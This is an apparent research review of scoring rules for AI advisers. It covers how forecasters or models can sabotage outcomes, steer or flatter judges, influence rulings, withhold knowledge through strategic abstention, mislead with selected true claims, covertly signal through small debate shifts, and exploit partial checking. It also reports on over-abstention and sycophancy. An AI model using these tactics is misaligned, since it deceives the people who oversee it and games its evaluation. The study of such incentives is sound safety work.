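An AI agent that can send emails or change code could make its forecast come true without influencing anyone's beliefs. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the examples of a market on terrorist attacks, which may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully, which may encourage sabotage.

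Suppose an employee thinks the release has a 60% chance of success. An honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. If the employee forecasts 0% and ruins the release, the penalty is zero.

Shi and colleagues characterize all the proper scoring rules that give forecasters no reason to harm the person who asked for the forecast. A success bonus again removes the incentive for sabotage here. If a successful release earns an extra 1, the honest employee expects 0.36 and the saboteur gets nothing.

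Shi and colleagues show that safe payments to n forecasters can cost on the order of n times as much as ordinary ones. A likely reason is that an ordinary market can pay each trader only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total payment doesn't grow with the number of traders. But if any trader could ruin the release, each needs a personal stake in its success.

Joint scoring rewards secret sabotage more than the plain Brier score does. An employee who ruins the release and forecasts 0% would score 0.36 better than an honest rival who forecasts 60%, whereas the gain from sabotage under the plain Brier score was 0.24. Hudson's proofs don't cover this case, because the saboteur knows something the rival doesn't. A developer who uses joint scoring to stop an adviser from steering the judge therefore also has to restrict what the adviser can do besides forecasting.

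### Influencing the wording and the ruling

Even if an adviser can't change events, it may be able to change what counts as success. For example, a contractor who is asked how likely a software migration is to succeed might define success as "running on the new servers by Friday" and say 99%. If the system is running on Friday but crashes every hour, the forecast gets a nearly perfect score, even though it misled a judge who read 99% as the chance of a working system.

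The choice of categories can mislead a judge just as easily. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace an old software system. The company values the four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 25% | 5% |
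| Major failure | 5% | 20% |

Counting all four results, the old system is worth slightly more, at 7.6 compared with 7.45. Suppose the company hears only that the new system has a 75% chance of meeting or exceeding the target and the old one 70%. If it assumes that the results within each group are equally likely, it values the new system at 7.75 and the old one at 7.4, and switches. Both forecasts were accurate, but they didn't show that a major failure was four times as likely with the new system.

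Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to supply the simplest categories that contain everything relevant to the decision, because the judge can't tell when an important distinction is missing. It is possible with two advisers, if one proposes the categories and the other may split them further. If the split changes the judge's decision, the second adviser gains and the first loses. Here the second adviser would separate minor from major failures. Hudson and colleagues also tried the method with language models that chose tests for computer code, and report that a weaker judge could use a small set of tests to tell which of two programs was better.

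The adviser may also be able to influence the ruling itself, particularly if an AI model reads the adviser's report before deciding whether the claim came true. If an adviser's evidence supports 70% and it reports 95%, the exaggeration normally adds 0.0625 to its expected Brier penalty. That increase disappears if the confident report also raises the chance of a "true" ruling by about seven percentage points.

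*Beyond Self-Resolution* derives a general limit of this kind. Honesty remains the best policy if

$$\gamma > D + 2L\varepsilon,$$

where γ is what honesty would earn over misreporting if the adviser had no influence on the ruling, D is the adviser's outside interest in the judge's decision, L is how strongly its payment depends on the ruling, and ε is how far its report can shift the chances of each ruling. The factor of 2 allows for an evaluator that is already biased as well as one that the adviser manipulates, which in the worst case roughly halves the seven points.

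Larger payments for accuracy can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision. But if the adviser can influence the ruling, they increase the reward for manipulating it as much as the reward for honesty, so the influence itself has to be reduced. For a migration, *Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests using the adviser's report to inform the choice of contractor, but using hidden tests, system logs or later audits to decide whether the work succeeded. Settling some claims at random by an independent check also helps, in proportion to how often it happens.

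Objective criteria can sometimes be manipulated too. Some prediction markets settle bets by the price of an asset at a set time, and a trader with a large bet can buy or sell the asset to move that price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models this and finds that manipulators profit at the expense of ordinary traders and make the asset's price less informative. It also cites July 2026 press reports of a study that found signs of manipulation in Bitcoin bets on Polymarket, the largest prediction market.

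### Whether trained models learn to do this

The theorems describe an adviser that maximizes its expected score and knows how the judge will react. They show what a reward favours, which may differ from what a model learns.

Hudson tested steering in a small simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated judge chose among the options using forecasts from the model being trained. Models trained on ordinary log scores learned to steer. Their forecasts became more accurate for the option the judge chose but less accurate across all options, and the judge's results stopped improving early. Under joint scoring, accuracy and the judge's results both kept improving.

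This is weak evidence about language models. Hudson's training procedure calculated how each forecast would change the judge's choice and adjusted the model accordingly, so training didn't rely on trial and error to find that influence. Training on questions whose outcomes are already fixed wouldn't reward influence. Hudson thinks a model could still learn to use its influence if it searches for high-scoring forecasts, if developers keep whichever models score best in use, or if it optimizes for a good score in new situations where it has the information that it can affect the outcome.

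Language models have learned closely related behaviour. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it chose answers that were certain to be wrong. But that model controlled the answer directly, whereas an adviser would have to persuade a judge to choose the bad option. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model trained on a proper score learns to do that.

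Influence over the ruling is better documented. The solver in the DeepMind experiment learned to write comments in the judge's voice. Its reward wasn't a proper score, but doing this would also improve a proper score if the same judge settled the claims. *Beyond Self-Resolution* also cites evidence that AI judges favour text they recognize as their own, so an adviser built on the same model as the judge may have some influence without trying.

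Hudson also tried to correct models that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for influence, as training on past events would do, reduced the steering. Joint scoring of two different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further.

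## Silence and selective claims

Even an adviser that can't influence events or rulings can protect its score by choosing which claims to make, because a scoring rule penalizes only the probabilities the adviser states. If abstention, which means declining to make a claim or give a probability, scores 0 and every forecast receives a Brier penalty, an adviser whose evidence supports 90% expects to lose 0.09 by saying so and nothing by abstaining. A forecast matches abstention only when the adviser is certain, so abstention is the best policy on nearly every question.

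### Paying the adviser to speak

A designer can offset the penalty with a fixed payment, b, for each forecast. The payment doesn't depend on the stated number, so the Brier score remains strictly proper. An honest adviser expects

$$b-p(1-p),$$

and gains by speaking only when this is positive. With a payment of 0.16, it speaks only if its probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An adviser whose evidence supports 70% expects −0.05 if it says so and −0.11 if it says 95%, so it can't get around the threshold by exaggerating.

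| Payment for each forecast | An honest adviser speaks when its probability is |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | below 10% or above 90% |
| 0.16 | below 20% or above 80% |
| 0.21 | below 30% or above 70% |
| More than 0.25 | anything |

A threshold suits a judge who has many claims to review and can check only some of them. An editor approving 200 factual statements mainly wants to know which ones to look up. If the editor knows the payment is 0.16, they can infer from the adviser's silence that the adviser gives a statement between a 20% and an 80% chance of being true. But a doctor deciding whether to operate would treat a 25% chance of cancer very differently from a 75% chance, and the adviser would say nothing in either case.

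Staying silent on uncertain questions also makes an adviser's record look better. Suppose its honest probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Its average Brier penalty is 0.167 if it answers every question and 0.087 if it answers only when its probability is below 20% or above 80%, although it knows no more. A score therefore means little without the adviser's coverage, the share of questions it answered. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) makes the converse point that low coverage can't be judged a failure without knowing the error rate that came with it.

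### Confidence targets

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply a similar threshold to answers that come without a probability. Each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right therefore expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

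from answering, which is positive only when p is above t. With a target of 75%, an error costs 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this target as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

At a target of 80%, this is the coarse question that Danz and colleagues suggested, with the stakes multiplied by five. An answer shows only that the adviser's confidence is above the target, but a developer can learn more by repeating the test at several targets and comparing how often the model is right, wrong and silent. Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviorally calibrated" if it adjusts correctly to each target.

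"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends that developers state the confidence target in the question, because no single policy suits every penalty. A model that answers readily does best when the penalty for errors is small, and one that abstains more often does best when it is large, but a model that knows the penalty can adapt. The paper also recommends including these targets in the main benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines gave no credit for "I don't know" and so rewarded guessing.

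### What models do when errors cost more than silence

In a successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Right, no penalty stated | The same, with safeguard | Average score when an error costs 1 | The same, with safeguard |
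|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. However, it improves the score when the question states a penalty. On these questions, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

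Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA, with and without an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

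Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each error lost 3 points, GPT-5-mini would average −0.46 and o4-mini −2.10. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by 6 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 56. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so it had mostly stayed silent on questions it could not answer correctly.

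A benchmark that penalizes errors can still rank a useless model highly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. A model that never answered would have placed fourth, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. In practice, even the most reticent model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most reticent attempted 65%.

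On *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 56%, 50% and 49% of the questions, respectively. These rates are excessive only if the models could have answered many of the questions they declined, and refusal counts alone can't show whether they could. *KGHaluBench* suggests that a model that declines should at least tell the user where to find reliable information.

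*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to showing excess, because it tests models on concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made up an answer for 7.3% of them, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain on real ones, so part of their apparent ability to spot invented concepts was a general tendency to abstain.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

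Training can teach a model when to abstain. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before training, even when it was wrong. Afterwards it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on a trivia test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on graduate-level science. The total number of correct answers fell by less than 15%.

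How often a model answers depends heavily on the reward for silence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward while training two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. When "I don't know" scored −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B answered every question and was right 49% of the time. When it scored 0.3, the model never answered. If right and wrong answers score the usual 1 and −1, a reward of 0.3 for silence makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 65%. A model that is right half the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would then score best by never answering, so Granite may simply have learned to maximise its reward.

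With the same reward of 0.3, the larger Qwen-3-4B still answered most questions. It said "I don't know" to 41% of them, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. But on open-ended questions, neither model abstained often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. Wang and colleagues had found the same problem when training models to state low confidence.

A model can also start abstaining early in training and never stop. *KARL* (2026) describes this with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. An untrained model gets many questions wrong, so answering often earns less than abstaining, and abstention rises quickly. Once every response to a question is "I don't know", they all earn 0 and training has no better response to reinforce, even if the model could have learned to answer correctly.

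*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A penalty that makes it sensible for a trained model to stay silent may stop a model from improving during training. The paper suggests a fix close to RLCR, which scores stated confidence. Both need the reward for correctness to outweigh the confidence score.

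### Silence by an adviser that knows

A judge will usually take "I don't know" as a sign of ignorance, and models do tend to abstain when their confidence is low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, generally abstained only when its confidence fell below about 39%, and that it abstained more when told to use a higher threshold.

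Models' abstentions are an imperfect match for their uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on two-option questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time with that choice removed. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abstaining on such questions would still have been reasonable at a confidence target of 75%, but the models' explanation was unreasonable, since they attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable.

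An adviser can gain by withholding what it knows. Suppose an adviser has evidence that a product is 95% likely to be defective, and it receives 0.16 for speaking, minus a penalty for forecast error. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.0475, which leaves about 0.11 on average. The adviser therefore does better by staying silent if silence brings an outside benefit larger than that. A consultant rewarded for persuasion has such a benefit whenever the evidence hurts its case.

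When an adviser withholds what it knows, there is no false statement for a score to penalize. Suppose half of a supplier's parts are faulty and the adviser knows the condition of 80% of them. It reports the sound parts it knows about and says "I don't know" about the rest. Its reports are accurate, but 83% of the parts it is silent about are faulty, and a judge who takes the silence for ignorance will assume that only 50% are.

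A company may have a motive to make its model express less confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that a company can make a model uncertain about people the company would rather not serve, such as loan applicants from a particular group, while keeping the model accurate. An accuracy audit misses this because the model never openly rejects anyone.

An auditor could compare a model's "I don't know" with its internal confidence, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the words of an answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that right answers had higher internal confidence than wrong ones in 73% to 86% of comparisons, so high internal confidence behind an "I don't know" would be suspicious. This check wouldn't expose a provider that had altered the internal confidence itself.

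### Getting the adviser to answer

The most direct remedy is to require a probability for every question. An adviser whose evidence supports 95% confidence can still feign ignorance by saying 50%, but this adds 0.45² = 0.20 to its expected Brier penalty, nearly twice what silence adds when the penalty for silence is 0.16. An adviser that really doesn't know can honestly say 50%, which tells the judge that it doesn't know.

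Requiring answers without probabilities is much worse. Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess raised its errors from 21% of questions to 77%, and the judge could not have told from the bare answers which ones were guesses. If the extra answers had been marked "9% likely", the judge could have ignored them.

If the adviser chooses the questions, rewarding every forecast encourages trivial ones. A hundred claims as safe as "Paris is in France" would earn 16 points at 0.16 each. Letting the judge choose the questions prevents this and makes it harder for the adviser to avoid an awkward subject. But a judge can't ask about a danger that hasn't occurred to them, so the protocol also needs some reward for volunteering important facts.

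Developers can instead score coverage. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward for refusing a question that equals its estimated chance of getting that question wrong. If the agent would get a question right 90% of the time, refusing earns 0.1 and answering earns 0.9 on average. The reward for refusing also falls when the agent refuses more questions in a batch than the estimates predict.

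Rewarding each question separately matters because an adviser can satisfy an overall quota dishonestly. If it may skip 20 questions in 100 but is ignorant about only 15, it can conceal five answers it knows. The estimates of the adviser's ability are also a weak point, because an adviser that could fail deliberately while developers measured its ability would get a larger reward for silence later. For a judge with a particular decision to make, requiring the adviser to give probabilities on the judge's own questions seems better, provided someone can later determine the answers.

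### True statements that mislead together

An adviser that answers every question can still choose which facts to offer in support. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the term "paltering" for literally true statements meant to mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in models, separates inventing a source from quoting a real one selectively or out of context. Experiments on people have found that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also change how an audience interprets true information. *JANUS* (2026) builds on this work to test whether models distort information without stating anything false. Models can also be misled this way. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lying with Truths* that selections of individually true items led proprietary models to false conclusions in up to 74% of cases.

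Debate doesn't necessarily prevent selective claims. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. That debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points to neglect.

Suppose ten independent findings all show that the bridge is unsafe. Four are twice as likely if the cause was neglect as if it was overloading, and the other six are twice as likely if it was overloading. A judge who starts undecided and hears all ten should put the chance of neglect at 20%. A judge who hears only the first four, and doesn't realize that the debater selected them, will put it at 94%.

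The debater can state each of the four findings at 99% and incur a Brier penalty of only 0.0001 for each. The verdict that the bridge is unsafe is also correct. The opponent, who is arguing that the bridge is safe, has no reason to mention the other six findings, because they are further evidence that it is unsafe. A scored forecast of the cause would expose the slant, since saying 94% when the evidence supports 20% adds 0.55 to the expected penalty. But no one asked for that forecast, because the debate was about safety.

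Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about an earlier debate protocol, in which a debater works through a long computation and reports a probability at each step. A cross-examiner can challenge any step, which the judge then checks. Both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples, so the judge must tolerate small errors. A debater can use this tolerance to signal whether a hidden hypothesis, unrelated to the verdict, is true, by shifting every report slightly up if it is true and slightly down if it is false.

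Small enough shifts hardly affect the debater's chance of winning. The information they reveal about the hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift. The proof shows that shifts of up to 1/(16d) are safe for the debater, where d is at least 150 and rises with the computation's sensitivity to small errors. This limit is at most 0.04 percentage points, so revealing the hypothesis could take millions of steps. The result concerns how much the debate reveals about the hypothesis, not whether the judge ends up believing something false. It shows that a debater could pursue a hidden aim even when the reports are accurate and the verdict is correct, but not that a debater could mislead anyone as badly as in the bridge example.

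Increasing the debater's reward for accuracy may not remove the slant, because the hidden aim may outweigh the reward. Holland and colleagues instead let the cross-examiner challenge a persistent drift over the last W steps. Over many steps, honest sampling errors tend to cancel out, while a slant in one direction adds up. A debater whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most one time in 150, and an honest one with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time. Catching a shift of 1/(16d) requires a W of at least 256, so the judge has to check at least 256 steps instead of one.

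This check wouldn't catch the debater in the bridge example, who reported accurately but slanted the case by leaving out six findings. A more direct remedy would be to reward a second adviser for supplying omitted facts that change the judge's mind, much as Hudson and colleagues reward an adviser for splitting a category that hides an important difference. The judge would still have to say which beliefs matter, including beliefs about questions the debate was not meant to settle.

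## Claims that no one can readily check

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and people most need to oversee an adviser when they can't establish the outcome themselves. For example, a company may ask whether a large program contains a hidden backdoor, or a government whether a policy caused a fall in crime. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson. Sceptics can therefore object that scoring works only where judges need it least. A developer who wants to score claims that judges can't check must either find a substitute for the truth or pay to learn the truth about some of them.

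### Scoring against the judge's verdict

The cheapest substitute is the judge's own verdict. Suppose an adviser knows that a claim is false but has an argument for it that the judge accepts 80% of the time. If the developer applies the Brier score to the verdict, the adviser's expected penalty for stating q is

$$(q-0.8)^2+0.16.$$

The adviser gets the lowest expected penalty, 0.16, by stating 80%. Honestly stating 0% would raise the penalty to 0.8. As in Hubinger's market making, the rule rewards the adviser for predicting the judge's verdict, and the formula ignores whether the claim is true. An argument that convinced the judge 95% of the time would lower the penalty to about 0.05, so the score also favours more persuasive falsehoods. Barnes and Christiano expect almost any incentive without ground truth to reward an adviser that can "give the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors".

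The judge's mistakes do more harm if the adviser can predict them. If the judge errs at random and a reader knows how often, the reader can convert the adviser's report back to the honest probability. The reader can't do this when the adviser knows which falsehoods the judge finds convincing, because the adviser will report 80% both for one of those falsehoods and for a truth that the judge slightly doubts. A debate before the verdict helps only if it makes the verdict depend more on the truth, and only by that much.

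### Checking a random sample

Experts may be able to settle any given claim, but only at a cost that rules out checking them all. Suppose they check a share a of the claims, chosen by lottery after the adviser has reported. If nothing else in the reward depends on the stated probability, honesty remains the best policy however small a is. But an adviser with a persuasion bonus of k times its stated probability collects that bonus on every claim and risks the Brier penalty on only a few. Its expected reward is

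$$kq-a\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right],$$

and it does best by stating q = p + k/(2a), or 100% if that sum exceeds 1.

| Share of claims checked, with k = 0.2 | Exaggeration before the cap | Statement when the evidence supports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | 70% |
| 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| 25% | 40 points | 100% |
| 10% | 100 points | 100% |

When experts check one claim in ten, the adviser claims certainty about everything, including claims it believes to be false.

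The developer can compensate by multiplying each penalty by 1/a, which is ten here. That restores the incentive that would exist if experts checked every claim, so the adviser again exaggerates by ten points. Reducing the exaggeration to one point would require a multiplier of 100.

Larger penalties on fewer claims make the rewards noisier. Stating 95% confidence when the evidence supports 70% still adds an expected 6.25 points to the total penalty over 100 claims. But checking one claim in ten and multiplying its penalty by ten raises the standard deviation of that added penalty from about 2.3 to about 7.5. To detect the exaggeration as reliably as by checking all 100 claims, the developer would need about 1,070 claims, of which experts would check about 107. Larger penalties therefore allow the same number of checks to cover more claims, but they don't reduce the number of checks needed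 to detect exaggeration.

The method fails if the adviser can tell which claims the experts will check. If it learns that they check only arithmetic, it claims certainty about everything else. It exaggerates by only one point on arithmetic, because there it is sure to face a tenfold penalty, so its checked record looks nearly perfect. Choosing the claims by lottery after the report prevents this, but only if experts can settle whichever claim is drawn. If no expert can settle a claim, the probability of checking it, a, is zero, and no penalty multiplier helps.

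Sometimes a person can check part of a claim. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organizer tests an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements against fixed records. If 10 of 50 requirements fail, the organizer has a more than 95% chance of finding a failure with 14 checks, whatever the AI says in the schedule's defence. If only one fails, as in an obfuscated argument, the organizer must check 48 of the 50 to have a more than 95% chance of finding it.

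People also make mistakes when checking. If the organizer gets each check right 98% of the time, a flawless schedule will appear to fail at least one of 14 checks about a quarter of the time. Adding checks therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that can't be checked now can be checked later. The Brier score still works on a forecast made ten years ago, but a developer can't wait ten years for results when training a model now. Developers can get outcomes immediately by asking the model about events that happened after its training data ended. These are mostly forecasts a few months ahead, though, and a model that is well calibrated about next month may not be well calibrated about 2040.

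Outcomes can also arrive later than planned. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organizers settled the bets at the market's final prices. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. The review points out that this doesn't show markets can work without outcomes, because the traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets.

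Some questions about cause and effect stay unanswered however long we wait. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a market that forecasts death rates with and without a health measure. The market may correctly forecast more deaths with the measure even if the measure saves lives, because governments may adopt it only when many people are already dying.

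### Training on questions with known answers

A developer could instead train the adviser on questions with known answers and hope it is equally candid about the rest. Training with calibration rewards (RLCR) improved calibration on unfamiliar subjects, though large errors remained. But those subjects also had answer keys, because researchers can measure transfer only where they know the answers. Such tests would not detect a model that behaved differently when no one could check.

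Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions depend on claims whose supporting arguments are too long or too fragile to check. They see trusting what a model has learned from its training data as one of two ways forward. (The other is to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws.)

Whether a model trained to be candid on checkable questions stays candid on uncheckable ones probably depends on its other rewards. It has little incentive to treat the two differently if the developer never rewards confidence on uncheckable questions. A persuasion bonus on those questions would give it a strong incentive to tell them apart, which is easy when one is about the causes of a war and the other is about algebra. One partial test would be to train the model on easily checked questions with a persuasion bonus throughout, then pay experts to settle a set of hard questions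 that gave the model no sign they would be checked.

### Scoring advisers against one another

When the truth is unavailable, an adviser can also be scored against what other advisers say. The simplest version rewards two advisers when they agree. Suppose 5% of programs contain a backdoor and each adviser runs its own test, which is right 80% of the time. An adviser whose test finds a backdoor should expect only a 30% chance that the other's test found one too. It is therefore more likely to be rewarded if it says "no backdoor", which would deprive the judge of an important warning.

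Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better method in 2005, called peer prediction. It converts each adviser's report into a forecast of the other adviser's report and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. In the example, "backdoor" becomes a 30% forecast that the other adviser will say "backdoor", and "no backdoor" becomes a 21% forecast. An adviser whose test found a backdoor believes the chance is 30%, so it does best by reporting "backdoor", even though the other adviser will probably disagree. The incentive is weak, however, because lying adds only 0.009 to the expected Brier penalty.

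To make the conversion, the designer must know how common backdoors are and how reliable the tests are. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) stresses two further limits. Each adviser's evidence must be statistically related to the other's, and honesty is only one of several equilibria, some of which may score at least as well. In one such equilibrium in this example, both advisers always say "no backdoor" without running their tests, and they average a penalty of 0.04, compared with 0.18 for two honest advisers.

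### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know the odds in advance. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives

$$\log_2\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}-\sum_j x_j\log_2\frac{x_j}{y_j},$$

where x is the share of respondents who gave an answer, y is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions.

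Suppose a survey asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty per cent of respondents say yes and expect 90% to agree. The other 40% correctly say no and expect 40% to agree. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 17%, below the actual 40%, so "no" scores 1.20 bits. "Yes" is less common than predicted and scores −0.35 bits, and those who gave it lose another 0.45 bits for their poor predictions. The right answer scores higher even though most respondents got it wrong and no one looked it up.

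This worked because the minority anticipated the common mistake. If the minority had expected 90% of people to share their knowledge, they would have scored −0.35 in total and the mistaken majority would have scored 0.23.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) states that the method assumes respondents start from the same prior beliefs, treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, and belong to a large group. Under those conditions honesty is an equilibrium, but a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe scores just as well. The method also asks for an answer rather than a probability, so an adviser who is 55% sure of a claim and one who is 95% sure both answer "true".

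### Markets that settle on their last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a method for probabilities, the self-resolving prediction market. Forecasters report one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each report, a lottery may close the market, and the last forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. A forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

$$r\log_2\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

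Suppose the market is at 50% and a forecaster's evidence supports 70%. If the forecaster reports 70%, it expects the last forecast to average 70%, so its expected reward is 0.12 bits. If it reports 95% and later forecasters recognize the exaggeration, its expected loss is 0.35 bits. The difference, 0.47 bits, is the same as under the ordinary log score.

But if the last forecaster believes the 95% and repeats it, the exaggerator earns 0.71 bits. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore score each forecaster only against someone who reports at least a set number of steps later, and pay the last few a flat fee. If everyone in between adds independent evidence, one exaggerated report has little effect on the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, the market pays nothing, because no one improves on the previous forecast.

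The proof assumes rational forecasters who share prior beliefs and whose evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Ten copies of one model reading the same documents don't meet the last condition. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments for future work. The 2024 review of belief elicitation is sceptical of settling an ordinary market on its own prices, and calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value".

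### Tests on language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer. If the expert gives the other model's answer a 10% chance at first and 20% after reading the answer being scored, the scored answer earns one bit.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it further on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by this score restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rankings from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly restored less.

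Larger experts did worse. For individual answers, the score's correlation with correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model did better as an ordinary judge, at 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it reads because it can't solve the problem itself. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

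The method also depends on who takes part. When two or more of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive participants higher scores than the honest ones. A much smaller expert still scored the honest participants higher when two were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three were.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to defer to a user's opinion. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, gave 64 responses to each true-or-false training question, each with a prediction of how people would answer. These responses served as the survey population, so training needed no answer key. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Training directly on the correct answers did about as well.

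The result was hard to reproduce on other models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size showed no significant improvement on this test. Phi-3 began giving the same answers with or without the user's opinion, so the researchers returned to an earlier version. In a run without the prediction penalty, SmolLM3 gave one answer to everything. If all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement, each scores zero, so training has nothing to correct. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward would preserve the errors of a model with mistaken beliefs.

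*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring method that does not reward blanket agreement. Several different models mark another model's answers right or wrong. For each pair of reviewers, the method multiplies the number of answers both marked right by the number both marked wrong, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. With four of each kind of agreement and one of each kind of disagreement, the result is 15 (4 × 4 − 1 × 1). A reviewer that marks every answer right gets zero. The reward is the product of the results from two separate batches of answers.

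The method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing ones on several question-answering benchmarks. But the formula also gives high scores to two reviewers with the same misconceptions, because they will agree on both "right" and "wrong" verdicts.

### Errors that models share

Language models share many misconceptions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put four sets of yes-or-no questions to five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They combined the answers using five methods, including a majority vote and a rule that picks whichever answer is more common than the models predicted. No method was consistently more accurate than a single response. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, all five methods did no better than chance.

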